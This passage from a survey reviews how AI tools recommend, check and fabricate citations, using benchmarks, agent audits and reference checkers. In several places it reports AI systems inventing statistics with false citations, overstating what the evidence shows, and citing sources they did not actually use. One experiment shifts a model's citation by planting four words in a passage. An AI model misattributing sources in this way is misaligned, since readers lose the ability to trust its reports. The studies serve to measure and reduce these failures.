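CiteGuard may also be less useful outside computer science. With another model, Kimi-K2, it scored 59.7% on CiteME, 55.0% on excerpts from physics and mathematics, and 28.3% on excerpts from biomedicine. The last two figures come from only 20 excerpts each, and Choi and colleagues give no human score for them, so the biomedical excerpts may be harder.

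The choice of database also affects the results. When the team replaced Semantic Scholar with arXiv's search service, which has fewer search functions and covers fewer papers, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 68.1% to 43.1%.

### Whole reference lists

In *What Should I Cite?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test both forms of the task, using 7,267 reference lists and 8,541 positions in the text of computer science papers. Their collection has 554,719 papers. For the list task, the program receives only the manuscript's title and abstract.

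| Retrieval method | Recall at 20 | MRR at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 2.8% | 0.140 |
| General embedding model (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 5.2% | 0.216 |
| The same model after training on citations | 9.7% | 0.322 |

The general embedding model in the middle row is the one that found 71.2% of cited papers in the astrophysics test. Recall is low here partly because an abstract gives few clues to the dozens of specific points that a paper will need to support, and because the collection is ten times larger. Also, 20 suggestions can cover at most a third of a list of 60 references. The MRR is more encouraging. A tool whose first right suggestion always came third would score 0.333.

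Zheng and colleagues got the improvement in the last row by training the model on 400,000 pairs, each a paper and a work it cites. This supports the argument that citing involves more than similarity, although a model trained this way also learns authors' good and bad citing habits.

The team then asked language models to write the reference lists, with and without ten retrieved papers to draw on. Retrieval raised GPT-5's recall at 20 from 6.1% to 7.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 5.5% to 7.6%. With retrieval, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's suggested papers that did not exist also fell, from 25.9% to 10.6%.

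Poor retrieval can be worse than no retrieval. When Zheng and colleagues replaced all the retrieved papers with irrelevant ones, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell to 3.1%, below its 3.8% from memory alone.

For single positions in the text, the team's score gives full credit for a correct paper ranked first and steadily less for lower ranks. With lists of 20 papers, the three example sentences above would average 0.63. GPT-5 with retrieval scored 0.121, and a model the team had trained on citation data scored 0.303.

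### Placing the citation as well

The test for ReCite, the recommender by Huang and colleagues, is closer to an author handing over a draft. It has 200 paragraphs from conference papers, with all citations removed, and 1,023 target papers. The program has to work out where citations belong and then fill them in.

Huang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (P, the share of the program's citations that are right) with recall (R, the share of the original citations it recovers) using the formula F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The strict score counts a citation as right only if it is in the right position and names the exact paper the author cited. The lenient score also counts a substitute if a language model judges it appropriate. A third score measures position alone.

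| Program | Position only | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCite | 89.71% | 39.15% | 55.14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.26% | 33.10% | 36.57% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest strict score of the general models in the comparison. ReCite beat it using three much smaller models of 4 billion parameters each. One marks the citation positions, another plans the search queries, and the third checks the candidate papers.

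Huang and colleagues credit this result partly to the checking, but ReCite's lead on the strict score seems to come mostly from placement. Dividing each program's strict score by its position score gives 44% for ReCite and 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so once a citation is in the right place, the two programs name the paper the author cited about equally often. Consistent with this, the team found in another experiment that replacing the trained checking model with an untrained version lowered the strict score by only about one point. An author who already knows which sentence needs a source would gain little from better placement.

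ReCite leads in choosing papers only on the lenient score, where the same division gives 61% against 47%. That score is less reliable because the judging model is given only the surrounding text and the candidate's bibliographic details and abstract. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar task and only the abstracts, it accepted just 16–17% of the citations that human authors had made correctly.

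### When the author's choice is the only right answer

Exact-match scores such as recall, CiteME's accuracy and ReCite's strict F1 count only the paper the author cited as correct. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out that with this kind of scoring, an equally good or better paper counts as an error. It also lists several biases in what authors cite, including a preference for work by familiar names and for papers that agree with their own views.

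*Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) notes that many journals and conferences limit space, so authors leave relevant papers out of their reference lists. Authors also cite papers they think little of. One chapter of the thesis, for example, cites several papers only to explain why it excludes them from detailed review.

The answer key also contains plain mistakes. If the rate in medicine is typical, about 8% of citations do not support the sentence at all, and a tool that matched authors perfectly would reproduce these mistakes. Since the author's own choices score 100% by definition, this kind of test can't show that a tool cites better than an author.

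One remedy is to have experts judge the alternatives. In their 2020 survey *Citation Recommendation*, Michael Färber and Adam Jatowt knew of no study that had done this. Choi and colleagues later had at least two annotators, all graduate students in computer science, judge the papers that CiteGuard suggested for the CiteME excerpts. An alternative counted as appropriate if it gave evidence at least as strong as the original's.

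| Program and model | First suggestion is the author's paper | First suggestion is a paper the experts accepted | An accepted paper is in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAgent, GPT-4o | 35.4% | 50.5% | 70.1% |
| CiteGuard, GPT-4o | 45.1% | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| CiteGuard, Qwen3 | 53.1% | 66.0% | 85.8% |
| CiteGuard, Kimi-K2 | 59.7% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| CiteGuard, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 71.6% | 82.6% |

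Counting acceptable alternatives as correct changes the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 leads Kimi-K2 by more than eight points at naming the paper the author cited, but the two are level at naming an acceptable one, and Kimi-K2 is ahead when five suggestions are counted. Scores rise by up to 18 points even though Press and colleagues chose excerpts meant to have only one answer. Exact matching probably underrates the tools by more on ordinary sentences, which are vaguer.

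In one case, the author cited a 1988 paper on a self-driving vehicle as the source for behavioural cloning, in which a program learns by imitating examples. CiteGuard suggested "A Framework for Behavioural Cloning" (2001), and the annotators accepted both papers. Another of the team's examples is less convincing. The sentence lists the datasets used in an experiment, including one of pet photographs, and the author cited "Cats and dogs" (2012). CiteGuard suggested "The truth about cats and dogs" (2011). A sentence that names a dataset should normally cite the paper that introduced it, even if another paper is closely related.

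The expert scores also have weaknesses. The annotators agreed with each other only 72.7% of the time, and they included some of the paper's authors, who had an interest in the result. They judged only papers that the programs had suggested, so the scores cannot show whether the programs all missed a better source.

Other researchers have looked for a better answer key. Basseri and colleagues took their sentences from review articles because experts choose citations for these with particular care. Re-ranking the suggestions by citation count or date generally made the results worse, which suggests that the experts were not just choosing the most famous or newest of several similar papers. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (2024) uses papers that peer reviewers told authors they should have cited. All the methods in that study did much worse on these papers than on ordinary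 reference lists. This key is especially relevant to whether a tool can improve on an author's choices, because every right answer is a paper the author had left out. However, peer reviewers can have biases too, including towards their own work.

### Test papers in the training data

A language model may have been trained on the test's source papers with their citations in place. It could then fill in a missing citation from memory instead of working out which paper fits, and its score would overstate how well it would handle a new manuscript. Knowing the cited papers themselves doesn't create this problem, because that knowledge would also help with a new manuscript, just as wide reading helps a researcher recall sources without searching.

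Press and colleagues tried to stop models from answering CiteME questions from memory. They asked GPT-4o each question five times without search and removed every excerpt it got right, which eliminated 124 of the original 254. CiteAgent therefore scored 35.3% on excerpts that its own model, GPT-4o, could not answer from memory, and it would presumably have scored higher on the full set.

The filter doesn't work for other models. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 38.7% of the remaining questions without search and 61.3% with it, so memory could account for well over half of its successes. For CiteGuard, Choi and colleagues read some of the shortest successful runs and found no sign that the agent had known the answer in advance. Its search terms came from the excerpt. This is weak evidence, since the agent could still have recognised a familiar title in the search results. Running DeepSeek-R1 without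 search, as Press and colleagues did with o1-preview, would be a better check.

Huang and colleagues confirmed that none of the 1,023 target papers appeared in the citation decisions they used to train ReCite. They expect that the larger models in their comparison had been trained on many of the test papers, which would make ReCite's lead more impressive. *ATTRICITE* (2026), a study of another small model trained to recover citations, cautions that differences between model families may partly reflect such exposure. The study avoids this problem when it compares one model before and after citation training, because both versions started from the same checkpoint.

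A recommender should not suggest papers that appeared after the manuscript, and CiteAgent's search filters these out. *Public Profile Matters* found that enforcing consistent chronological order cut the collection in one standard test, ACL-200, from 19,776 papers to 7,108, so scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

### Finding a whole literature

A review should cover all the relevant papers, so testing whether a tool finds them requires a list of what they are. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. The manual search for that review found 102 articles containing the exact phrase, published between 1968 and 2023. Of these, 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing.

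In July and August 2026, the team gave five AI tools the same instructions to find such articles. Three were online research agents. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, run on the user's computer and can control a web browser. The team later ran these two again after logging in to a university library.

| Tool | Model | Found without login | Found with login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
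| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web interface) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Without the library login, the five tools together found 57 of the 102 articles. Gemini's answer gave a count of 35 but named only 16, so the true total may be slightly higher. Most authors would not need to cite every passing mention, but each tool also found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial articles.

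The large gain from logging in shows that access was the main obstacle, though subscriptions were only part of the problem. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals are free to read after a year, but the society's website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the 11 there, and let Codex in, which found 8. The journal *Weather* offers its articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a text search can't find a phrase inside them. Web of Science searches titles, abstracts and keywords but not full text, and it returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", compared with 183 from Google Scholar.

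These obstacles make older articles harder to find. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Logging in removed the difference for Codex but not for Claude Code, which still found only 39% of the articles published before 2000.

The human reviewers had access to subscription databases, so it is fairer to compare them with the two tools after login, when the tools found about four-fifths of what the reviewers had found. But the test covers only one topic and one run of each tool. Searching for an exact phrase is also simpler than most literature searches, where authors use different words for the same idea. The test leaves out specialised literature tools such as OpenScholar.

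The five tools named no fabricated articles, though two of the reports gave real articles the wrong titles. The team excluded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the review's own public dataset. That search did produce a nonexistent article, with a DOI belonging to an unrelated paper.

To test how well the tools interpret articles, the team gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles as PDFs and asked for a table describing each one. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also labelled many passing mentions as substantial. Codex mislabelled 79% of them, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Codex called 84 of the 102 articles substantial, so its finding all 18 shows little about whether it can tell the two categories apart. An author who relied on these labels would cite many articles for a subject they barely discuss.

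The tools were better at copying text. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the article word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

The team also asked each tool to write a review from the same PDFs. Codex cited 27 articles and left out five of the 18 substantial ones. Claude Code included all 18, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles.

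## Does the cited paper support the sentence?

An article that mentions the Spanish plume once in passing is a real source on the right subject, but it may not support the sentence that cites it. Someone has to compare the two to check. Research agents often fail this test. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examined three agents and reports that citations supported between 7.1% and 58.7% of the sentences that needed one, depending on the agent.

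A source fully supports a sentence if everything in the sentence follows from the source. It partially supports the sentence if it establishes some of it and leaves the rest open. It does not support the sentence if it gives no reason to believe it, even if it covers the same topic. It contradicts the sentence if the two cannot both be true.

The sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes" makes two claims. A trial that found both effects fully supports it, and a trial that measured only blood pressure and found a drop partly supports it. A paper on how chemists make the drug gives no support. A trial in which the drug caused more strokes contradicts it.

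Many automatic checkers treat this question as natural language inference. An entailment model takes a passage and a sentence and estimates the probability that the passage implies the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. It has no separate label for partial support.

### Relevant papers that fall short

The hardest cases involve sources on the right subject. Suppose a trial finds that a drug may reduce relapses, with a margin of error that includes no effect, and a later paper cites it for the claim that the drug reduces relapses. A similarity search would rank the trial highly because the drug, the illness and the direction of the effect all match. But the trial doesn't support the claim, since it leaves open whether the drug works.

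A study in mice does not show that an effect occurs in people, though it may be a good reason to run a human trial, and an author could cite it for that. Readers can easily miss that a mouse study is being cited for a claim about people if the sentence says only that the drug shrinks tumours, because most will assume that means in patients.

If a sentence cites a review article for one trial's result and the review reports that result correctly, the review is a poor choice of source, but the citation is not a misattribution.

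In *BibAgent*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) classify all three as miscitations but give each its own category: overstated evidence, a finding applied outside its setting, and an invalid source. Their other two categories are distorted content and untraceable references. One citation can have several of these faults, so they check in a fixed order and record the first failure. They check whether the reference can be traced, then whether the source is valid, then whether its content matches, and finally scope and strength.

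A true sentence can also cite the wrong source. Dassen et al. (2026) give an example in which a model states a correct fact from the first of its documents but credits it to the second, which conflicts with that fact. Someone who checked only whether the sentence was true would miss the error.

### Scoring a passage

Most studies split a text into claims, fetch the source cited for each one, have a person or a model judge whether the source supports the claim, and combine the judgments into a score.

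SourceCheckup automates this check for medical answers. According to the prompts in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), one model reads a medical text and writes a question that the text can answer. The model under test then answers in two or three sentences and gives a web address for every medical fact. Another prompt splits the answer into separate facts, leaving out remarks about the answer's limitations, so each fact can be compared with the sources.

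Splitting a text into claims can change its meaning. "In men over 60, the drug lowered blood pressure and prevented strokes" might produce the claim "the drug prevented strokes". A judge could then reject a claim that the original sentence never made, or approve one that is missing its qualification.

A study's result also depends on whether it counts supported facts or fully supported answers, even when the underlying judgements are identical. If each fact in a five-fact answer has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the whole answer will be fully supported only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

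The usual scores are citation recall and citation precision, which come from ALCE, a test introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines recall as the share of sentences that their cited passages support, and precision as the share of citations that help to support their sentence. In this invented passage, four sentences cite five sources, A to E.

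| Sentence | What the cited sources report | Supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure. [A, B] | A found this effect; B tested a different drug | Yes | A |
| It works in both men and women. [C, D] | C tested only men; D tested only women | Yes, by both together | C and D |
| The effect lasts for a year. [E] | E followed patients for six months | Only in part | None, on a strict count |
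| Few patients have side effects. | No source cited | No | None |

The sources fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations help, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. A more generous reader might also count E, since it covers half the period, and put precision at 80%. ALCE's entailment model cannot detect partial support, so its automatic precision score would be 60%.

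A program could raise its recall by attaching every paper it found to every sentence, but its precision would fall. Recall also depends on which sentences need a citation. If the fourth sentence were common knowledge, a judge could leave it out, and recall would be 2/3.

### Where research agents lose the source

In a typical research agent, a searcher reads web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Comparing the report with the original pages will reveal an unsupported sentence, but not which model introduced it.

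*Who is the Agent to Blame?* instead compares each model's output with the material that model received. A judging model first looks for text in the input that supports the sentence. If it finds too little, it records a hallucination. Otherwise it checks for three citation errors:

- The sentence relies on input that had no source.
- The sentence has support in the input but gives no citation.
- The sentence gives some of the necessary citations but leaves out others.

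The method traces an error in the final report to its origin, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passed the statement on correctly, the method next checks the model that supplied it, and so on.

The researchers applied this to the three top-ranked open-source agents on a public leaderboard in May 2026, using 20 questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, where the information was in its input but the source was missing or incomplete. An author could fix many of these by checking the agent's notes.

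TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious. Hallucinations made up 95% of them, and the orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. These errors are harder to notice than missing citations because a reader has to open the source to find them. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator used a much smaller model than those of the other two systems, which may explain the difference.

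Models that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output. AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the documents from a query together, made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the researcher that used its results made them in 70.8%. AI-Q's orchestrator had a lower rate, 30.9%.

The tracing attributed most of the final errors to the orchestrator, partly because many faulty notes never reach the report. It also works backwards and stops at the first error it meets, so a mistake by the orchestrator hides any earlier mistake behind the same sentence. The 84.7% therefore shows where the last error occurred, and correcting the orchestrator alone might expose earlier errors.

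The team tried two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. Replacing the researcher's notes with excerpts from the original pages raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information instead raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the gains in recall are uncertain.

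### Qualifications lost between source and report

A report can cite a supporting source for every claim and still mislead readers by leaving out exceptions found in the same sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence and is at least partly supported, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

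Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, a model searches all the documents cited in the report for supporting evidence, and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The program groups the results by topic so that a judging model can compare results on the same topic. The judge then gives a score from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe.

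They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table shows the largest set, which had 65 questions. The two GPT-5.6 models and the two Claude models used ordinary web search.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
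| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Gemini also cited far more documents than the GPT models, but this probably doesn't explain its result. The additional documents gave the search for contrary evidence more material, which could have made Gemini's score worse. Within each system, however, reports with more documents scored almost the same as those with fewer.

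In one claim that scored 4, the report said that models built on self-attention, the mechanism behind the Transformer, need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't apply elsewhere). The cited papers showed that some vision transformers perform well with less computing power in particular comparisons. But they also showed that these models often have at least as many parameters as their rivals and can overfit more when training data is scarce.

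In another case, a report said that combining three techniques would keep a very large model fast. The sources showed that each technique could save time in some settings, but none tested all three together. Citing one paper for each technique would make the sentence look well supported.

One likely cause is that the models seldom open the papers they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts, whose median length of 585 characters rarely leaves room for a study's limitations.

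To test this explanation, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again for 61 of the questions. In some runs they gave the model the full text of the documents it had originally cited, and in some they told it to match the strength of its claims to the evidence.

| Share of claims scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report from web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
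| Web search with instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents without instructions | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

The combination worked much better than either change alone. A model can't include a limitation it wasn't given, and it may leave out one it was given unless the prompt requires it. The new reports were longer and contained slightly fewer conclusions, but their main messages often stayed the same. In one answer, the claim that important parts of a neural network should never be permanently frozen became a sentence listing freezing as one of several ways to protect them.

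A model may write a review that adds little even when it has the full papers. In the Spanish plume study, two experts scored the tools' reviews of the 102 PDFs without knowing which tool wrote each one. They found the reviews largely accurate but with little insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise authors not to use such a review as a first draft, but to check each claim it makes.

### Did the model use the paper it cites?

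A model can write a sentence from memory and then find a paper that supports it. Researchers call a citation correct if the source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model also relied on that source when it wrote the sentence. Wallat et al. (2025) found that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether adding words to a passage could change which passage a model cites. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger passage was still available.

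The model cited passages containing planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions based on other web pages. Without the planted words, it never cited those passages for those claims. Three versions of the model trained to search and answer correctly did about as badly, so rewarding correct answers did not make the model's citations more faithful.

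The planted words make the cartoon passage state part of the claim, so citing it is less absurd than it first appears. The experiment shows that a few matching words can shift a citation from a better source to a worse one, but not whether the original answer came from the Ledger passage or from memory.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and supplied either a document with the answer or an irrelevant one. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts made it start a citation.

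An important early signal came from the name "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. The internal activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive signals. The model therefore seems to decide whether to cite partly by matching names, while a parallel process produces the answer. Matching names works well when a document contains a single fact, but it could easily lead to misattribution in a scientific paper, which can name the right drug and disease without reporting the claimed effect. The study covered only one model, and most of the analysis used very short documents.

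In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) estimated how often models answer from memory by changing a fact, usually a date, in every document a model received. If the model repeated the changed fact, it had used the documents, and if it gave the true one, it had relied on memory. Across six small and mid-sized models, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers, with the highest rate in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

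How often models ignored their sources depended on how far the team moved the date. For one model, the rate was 4.6% for changes of 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd date even if it would have used the document's true one, so the higher figures probably overstate how often models ignore their sources in ordinary use. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model tested gave both dates and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

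Asking the model which sources it used only partly solves the problem, because its account can be wrong in two ways. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines an omission as leaving out a source that influenced the answer, and a false attribution as naming one that did not.

For the reader of a finished paper, whether a reference supports the sentence matters more than whether the sentence was based on it. Scientists also write sentences from memory and then look for a reference, and the result is acceptable if the reference supports the sentence. But searching for agreement tends to miss contrary evidence, and a model that gets a fact wrong may cite a paper that only appears to support it.

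Some tools are built to work in this order, writing a draft first and adding citations afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares four such methods with four that cite while writing. Averaged over all the tests, human evaluators found that the sources backed every claim in 78% of outputs when citations were added afterwards and 69% when they were added during writing. But on the scientific dataset, the best methods of each type scored almost the same for citation correctness (26% and 27%).

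Retrieval made a much larger difference, raising the correctness of citations made during writing from 27% to 77% on a fact-checking dataset. Nearly all the methods ran on the same small Llama model, so current chatbots may score higher. Still, the results suggest that an author should care more about what a tool can search than about when it adds the citation.

### How reliable are the judges?

Most of these results depend on a model's judgement of whether a source supports a sentence. In ALCE, the automatic judge's verdicts matched people's 85.1% of the time for citation recall but only 77.6% for precision. People considered about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant to be helpful. This disagreement arose largely because the judge could not detect partial support.

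Newer judging models make harder decisions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compared a judging model with graduate students who assigned 50 sentences to six categories. The model chose the same category 76% of the time. After allowing for chance, its agreement with the final human labels was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two people working independently agreed with each other somewhat more, scoring 0.71.

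On smoothing, the judging model gave exactly the same score as one annotator for 56% of 73 claims, and two annotators matched each other on 58%. The model therefore seems about as consistent as a person, though people often disagree on this question. But the annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the model scored 3 or more, so the shares in the smoothing tables could be too high. The ranking of the systems is less likely to be affected.

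Small entailment models can miss plain contradictions. Abbas and colleagues changed the dates in documents, then used one of these models to check answers against them. Answers from memory gave a date that no longer appeared in any document, so the checker should have rejected them. It did no better than chance, even when it read only the cited passage, and three other entailment models gave the same result. For one model's answers, the checker's average support score was higher when the cited passage gave a different date (0.329) than when the answer came from the documents (0.214).

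Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks are bound to fail here because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. This makes sense for ordinary documents, where the same passage would support the sentence whether or not the model used it. But in their test the passages disagreed with the answers from memory, so the result also shows that entailment models can overlook a wrong date. Authors should not rely on these models to check numbers.

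A judge's accuracy depends on how much of the source it can read. An abstract may give a trial's main result but leave out side effects and details of its method, so a judge with only the abstract will reject many correct citations, as GPT-4o did in the test by Choi and colleagues. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) checked medical answers against PubMed abstracts with an entailment model. That is a fair test if the answering model saw only the same abstracts, but it would be a poor way to check a published article.

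Lenient rules cause the opposite error. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of more than 2,400 problems, includes ScholarQA-CS2, which uses model judges to score long answers to computer science questions. The judges are instructed to count a relevant title as support when an answer does not quote the source. The title of the vision transformer paper, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, is relevant to a sentence about transformers and image recognition, but it contains no accuracy figure or dataset name. A high citation score under this rule could therefore mean only that a tool found papers on the right topic. The rule also favors a tool that provides no quotation over one whose quotation does not support the claim.

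### Checking finished papers

BibAgent applies these methods to whole manuscripts. It links each citing sentence to its reference and looks for the cited paper's full text. If it finds the text, it selects the ten paragraphs most similar to the sentence, narrows them to three, and divides those into overlapping windows of three sentences. An entailment model then estimates the probability that each window supports or contradicts the citing sentence, and the program accepts either verdict if its probability is above 0.9.

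If the result is unclear, the program adds the sentences on either side of the citation and tries again. If it is still unclear, the program runs a larger language model several times and takes the majority verdict, but reports the citation as undecidable if fewer than 60% of the answers agree.

To test BibAgent, Li and colleagues had a language model write 6,350 false citations to 254 recent papers from different fields. A second model and human experts checked the examples. With GPT-5, BibAgent detected and correctly explained 98.8% of the false citations, compared with 92.1% when GPT-5 read each paper in full. With a small Qwen3 model, BibAgent raised the rate more, from 54.8% to 80.2%. It also processed 45% to 79% less text than the full-paper method.

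These scores are much higher than an author should expect in practice. Each program had three attempts at every example, and one success was enough to count the example as correct. If the attempts were independent, a program that succeeded on only 54% of attempts would score 90% (1 − 0.46³). In addition, language models wrote the false citations, and real authors' mistakes may be less clear-cut.

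The main test contains only false citations, so it cannot show how often BibAgent would flag a correct one. Suppose a medical manuscript has 100 citations and eight are seriously wrong, about the rate in published papers. A checker that caught 95% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct citations would give about eight true warnings and nine false ones. If it wrongly flagged only 2%, there would be about two false warnings, and the author could quickly check every warning.

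When a paper is behind a paywall, BibAgent infers its content from statements in papers that cite it. It groups these statements, gives more weight to papers from influential journals or with many citations, and calculates a consensus from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (support). A score above 0.3 counts as support. The program abstains if it has fewer than six citing papers or they conflict too much. On the 3,810 simpler examples, this method scored 80.3% with GPT-5, compared with 36.2% when GPT-5 searched the web for the missing source.

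The consensus can be wrong, however, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, 72% of the papers that cited the 1980 letter about opioids used it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction. If all the citing papers had equal weight and the other 28% contradicted that claim, the score would be 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. BibAgent would therefore count the misattribution as supported unless its rule about conflicting papers made it abstain. The method is generally weakest where authors have copied a mistake from one another.

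Other tools also use more than a single passage. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model's reading of the text with the network of citations around a paper, then trains a less computationally demanding program to reproduce the language model's judgements. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that consults more evidence in stages.

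*RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts exact passages from the cited papers and shows them next to each citation. The 35 people who tried it said they trusted it, but their ratings do not measure its accuracy. The passages let an author judge directly whether the cited paper supports the sentence, although the program may miss a limitation elsewhere in the paper.

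## How well does software catch false references?

RefLens can quote a cited paper only if the paper exists. Reference checkers test for this by looking up every entry in a reference list. In tests, the better ones flag more than nine in ten false references, but they also flag some real ones. Because nearly all references in ordinary papers are real, even a low error rate on those can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

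### From a PDF to a verdict

CiteVerifier, the program used for the conference audit in *GhostCite*, follows the usual steps. It starts with a paper's PDF, which records where each character goes on the page but not where one reference ends and the next begins. A parser called GROBID finds the references and splits each one into fields such as title, authors and year. If GROBID fails, the program uses a language model instead.

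CiteVerifier then looks for the title, moving to the next step only if it has found no match:

1. It checks its own store of references from earlier searches.
2. It searches a local copy of DBLP, then Google Scholar.
3. It searches the web, which may turn up technical reports and papers too new for the databases.
4. It allows for the possibility that it misread the reference. A language model extracts the fields again, and the search starts over.

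To compare two titles, the program uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other. The usual way to convert this distance into a score is

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer title)

CiteVerifier accepts a reference if its best match scores above 0.9. "Attention Is All You Need" has 25 characters, counting spaces, so it would pass with two wrong letters (0.92) but not with three (0.88). A 100-character title would pass with nine wrong characters, enough to replace a whole word.

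The team supports its threshold of 0.9 with scores from two groups of references. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or less, mostly because of scanning errors, hyphens and typos, compared with 50.3% of the references that language models had written. But the team counted a model's reference as fabricated when it scored 0.9 or less, so the 50.3% does not show how many fabricated references the threshold catches. Better evidence comes from a check by hand, which found that 392 of 400 model-written references that CiteVerifier had rejected were fabricated, and that all 400 it had accepted were real.

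In the audit of published papers, most of CiteVerifier's 2,530 flags were false alarms, even after the team had filtered out extraction errors. The false alarms were 1,301 real papers that the searches had missed and 490 websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. Still, fewer than one in a thousand of the references checked were wrongly flagged.

The number of invalid references CiteVerifier missed is less certain. The team checked 400 references that CiteVerifier had accepted and found none invalid, but that result is compatible with up to about 0.7% of accepted references being invalid. Across the audit's 2.2 million references, that would mean roughly 16,000 missed invalid references, many times the number the audit found. CiteVerifier also compares only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors.

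### Five checkers on the same references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, published in July 2026, Badalova and Mayr ran five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 with problems. The table adds two rates calculated from their counts. Sensitivity is the share of the 33 problematic references that a checker flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

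| Checker | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
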